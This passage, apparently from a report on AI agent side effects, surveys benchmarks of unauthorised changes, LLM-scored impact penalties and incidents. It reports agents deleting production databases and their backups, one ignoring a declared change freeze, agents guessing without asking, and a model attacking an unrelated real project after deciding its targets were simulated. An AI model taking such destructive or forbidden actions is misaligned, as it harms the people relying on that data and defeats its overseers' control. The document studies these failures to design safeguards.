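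Penalizing the agent based on the morning comparison would hold it responsible for the colleague's edit. This is the same baseline problem as in the example of sushi on a conveyor belt. A log of only the agent's own changes avoids this problem, but it can miss delayed effects, such as those of a scheduled clean-up that the agent switched on.

Neither record contains the last column. To fill it in, the software would need information about which folders Dana can open, where Dana would look for the recordings and when Dana needs them.

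### Benchmarks that count unrequested changes

AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, was the first well-known test to check for unrequested changes. As *ProST* (2025) describes it, agents carry out 750 tasks in simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo, with data for about 100 invented users. A program then checks the final database against conditions the researchers wrote by hand, some of which rule out unexpected modifications. An agent must meet every condition, so one that does the job but also damages something fails the task.

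*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies a similar check to 507 business cases, such as insurance claims and returned purchases. The check compares the final database with a reference version that shows the correct result, so it detects extra effects such as duplicate records or changes to unrelated objects. For example, it detects when an agent changes a customer's policy correctly but also alters the coverage by accident.

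*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) scores the two things separately. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers specified the required result and also the changes that the user had authorised. A program takes the set W of changes the agent made and removes the authorised ones, along with a few bookkeeping changes that any agent would have to make:

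$$\text{unauthorised changes} = W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

If a user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, but the agent cancels that meeting and then the whole series, the cancellation of the series is left over. No language model judges the result, so anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same answer.

Each task contains one of four traps:

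| Trap | Example request | Unauthorised change | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email (there are two) | forwarding either one without asking | 38.8% |
| Extra work | Reply to a customer about an outage | also commenting on an internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | Reply to the latest request for a packet | replying to an older or similar email | 7.8% |
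| Knock-on effect | Move a review to 11am | sending outside partners new invitations nobody asked for | 6.5% |

Every model had instructions to ask a question if a request was ambiguous. The models still often guessed, especially when the items the request could refer to belonged to the same email thread or series of meetings.

The researchers ran eleven models once on each task. All of them are older than the strongest models of December 2026. Overall, the agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. The table shows six of the eleven:

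| Model | Goal met | Unauthorised change | Unauthorised change visible to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 14.4% |

Although GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met almost the same share of goals, DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes about three times as often, which a comparison of task success alone would miss.

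The paper reports that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. This is less alarming than it sounds because the ambiguous tasks have no required result, so every run on them counts as a success, even if the agent guessed. Among successful runs on the other tasks, the figure is 4.1%. More than half of the runs with an unauthorised change on those tasks also failed to meet the goal, so an ordinary test of task success would have flagged them.

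People also disagree about what a request permits. Three annotators reviewed a sample of the changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes, but not on some others, and the majority agreed with the program on 72 of the 78. For 13 requests that the benchmark treats as ambiguous, the annotators agreed only ten times that the agent should have asked.

SABench measures whether an agent's actions were permitted, not whether they interfered with anyone's goals. An extra comment on a ticket counts as a violation even if it doesn't block anyone's goal. An agent that deletes a shared file at its user's request gets a perfect score even if a colleague needed the file.

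### An impact penalty made of opinions

Few researchers seem to have tried an impact penalty on language-model agents. Choudhury and colleagues penalised favours that harmed an absent team. Overman and Bayati's method, which adjusts the penalty's weight after each violation, is closer to the penalties used in grid worlds. No published experiment seems to have trained a language-model agent with a penalty for reducing what other people can still do.

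Attainable utility preservation requires a calculation of how well the agent could pursue each of several other goals. That is impractical for an agent whose actions are sentences or commands, so Overman and Bayati replaced the calculation with the opinions of smaller models. In their text-based games, the main model scored about five possible actions by how useful they were. Five smaller models then scored each action, one for harm and the others for honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The penalty for action a adds up how far these scores differ from those of a baseline action a₀:

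$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|$$

The games had no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The agent took the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), where U(a) is the main model's score for action a.

In an invented example, an agent in a game wants a sword:

| Action | U | Δ | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.2 | Total if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
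| Steal it | 8 | 20 | **8** | 4 | −12 |
| Buy it | 6 | 4 | 6 | **5.2** | 2 |
| Leave it (baseline) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

The method adjusts λ as the game goes on. With a target violation rate of 15% and the step size from the experiments, a theft raises λ by 0.085 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.015. If the agent keeps facing this choice, it steals whenever λ is below 0.125. Two thefts push λ above that level, and purchases then lower it until the agent steals again. In the long run, about 15% of its choices are thefts, as the designer specified.

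This may be tolerable in a game, but not for an agent that can delete a company's only copy of a database. The method also assumes that the baseline action is harmless, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Like attainable utility preservation, it penalises improvements as well as harm.

The smaller models assess how ethical an action looks, but not what a particular person can no longer do after it. The method therefore still lacks the measure that would protect Dana.

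### How an agent deleted a course platform

In February 2026, an agent destroyed the database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) describes the incident in unusual detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move another website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases from a written description and lists everything it manages in a *state file*. Claude had advised keeping the new site separate from the course platform, but Grigorev put both in one setup to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

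1. The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Terraform therefore treated the existing servers as missing and began to create duplicates.
2. Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets.
4. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform.
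5. The agent then proposed to let Terraform delete everything on its list, which it described as cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't stop it.

The command deleted the servers, the database and its automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores, and one table had 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

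Grigorev's instruction was in effect the ownership rule from the shared disk, which lets an agent delete only what it created. The agent broke this rule because it acted on a wrong record of what it had created. An impact penalty would probably have failed for the same reason, since an agent that expects a command to remove only duplicates also expects it not to harm anyone's coursework.

### Asking before acting

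On 115 SABench tasks, requiring agents to ask for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% for three models, but the share of goals met fell by 13–17 percentage points. Part of this loss may come from the test, which doesn't simulate a full conversation with the user. In an office, someone would answer, though the work would take longer. SABench also tested having agents write a structured preview of each change before making it. Task success fell less, but unauthorised changes clearly decreased for only one of the models, Qwen 3.5 Plus.

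An agent can't practically ask about every step, so it or its software has to recognise which steps are risky. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these labels are only advisory and cites a system called POLAR that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The paper also reports that none of the models trained for it learned to ask which contact a user meant. Earlier work it cites suggests this is because ordinary training teaches models to fill in missing details, and they learn to ask only from examples of asking.

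Confirmation also depends on whether the person understands what they are approving. Grigorev saw the agent's proposal before the deletion but also assumed that the command would remove only duplicates, and so let it go ahead. A more useful confirmation request would have listed what the command would delete, including the course database by name. Grigorev now reviews such a list before every change and runs the commands personally.

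### Copies and undo

If an agent works on a copy, a person or program can compare the copy with the original and accept only the changes that the task required. This works for documents and program code but not for email, because the recipient has already read the message. In SABench, half of the runs with unauthorised changes included one that people outside the organisation could see.

The next best thing is to make changes reversible. In November 2026, the law professor William Baude described asking Claude to renumber some pages. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, which had kept copies.

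Backups protect data only if the agent can't delete them too. At DataTalks.Club, a single command deleted both the database and its automatic backups. In April 2026, a programming agent at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, deleted the company's main database and its backups in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that, according to Crane, of PocketOS, the hosting service had required no confirmation and had stored the backups close to the database. The host later restored the data from its own copies.

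OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. A penalty that counted only permanent losses would be close to zero here, even though PocketOS's customers went more than a day without their records.

After the deletion, Grigorev added several protections. Some backups are now outside Terraform's control, and Amazon's system blocks deletion of the database until someone turns off a separate setting. Every night, a program restores the latest backup and checks that the restored database works. An agent with enough permissions could still turn off the setting, but it would have to do so deliberately. These measures are sensible, but the evidence for them is mostly individual cases. Nobody seems to have measured how much damage they prevent across many agents and tasks.

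A written instruction is weaker without a barrier to enforce it. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent could still make them.

### When an agent's judgement of harm doesn't stop it

Language models can often judge whether an action would hurt anyone, so a designer might hope to do without social laws and impact penalties by asking the agent to consider this before each step. However, the PocketOS agent reportedly explained only after the database was gone that it had guessed and acted without permission.

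In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

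An impact penalty based on an agent's own judgement works only if the judgement is right and affects what the agent does. Here a correct judgement often had no effect. The judgement can also change while the agent is working. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation, and they found similar results in models from other companies. In a review of separate incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

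Any penalty that relies on the agent's own estimate of harm has a serious problem if the agent decides that the people affected don't exist. The agent then estimates the harm to them as zero, so the penalty for that harm is also zero, however heavily it is weighted.

A designer could instead put the question to a separate model that isn't working on the task, and have software block the action if the answer is yes. The Mythos 5 results give some reason to try this, since the model often recognised the harm when the researchers asked about it directly. But the checker could still miss some harms, and if it reads the agent's reasoning, it might accept the same bad argument that the people are simulated. Deletion protection and backups out of the agent's reach work whatever the agent concludes about the people affected.
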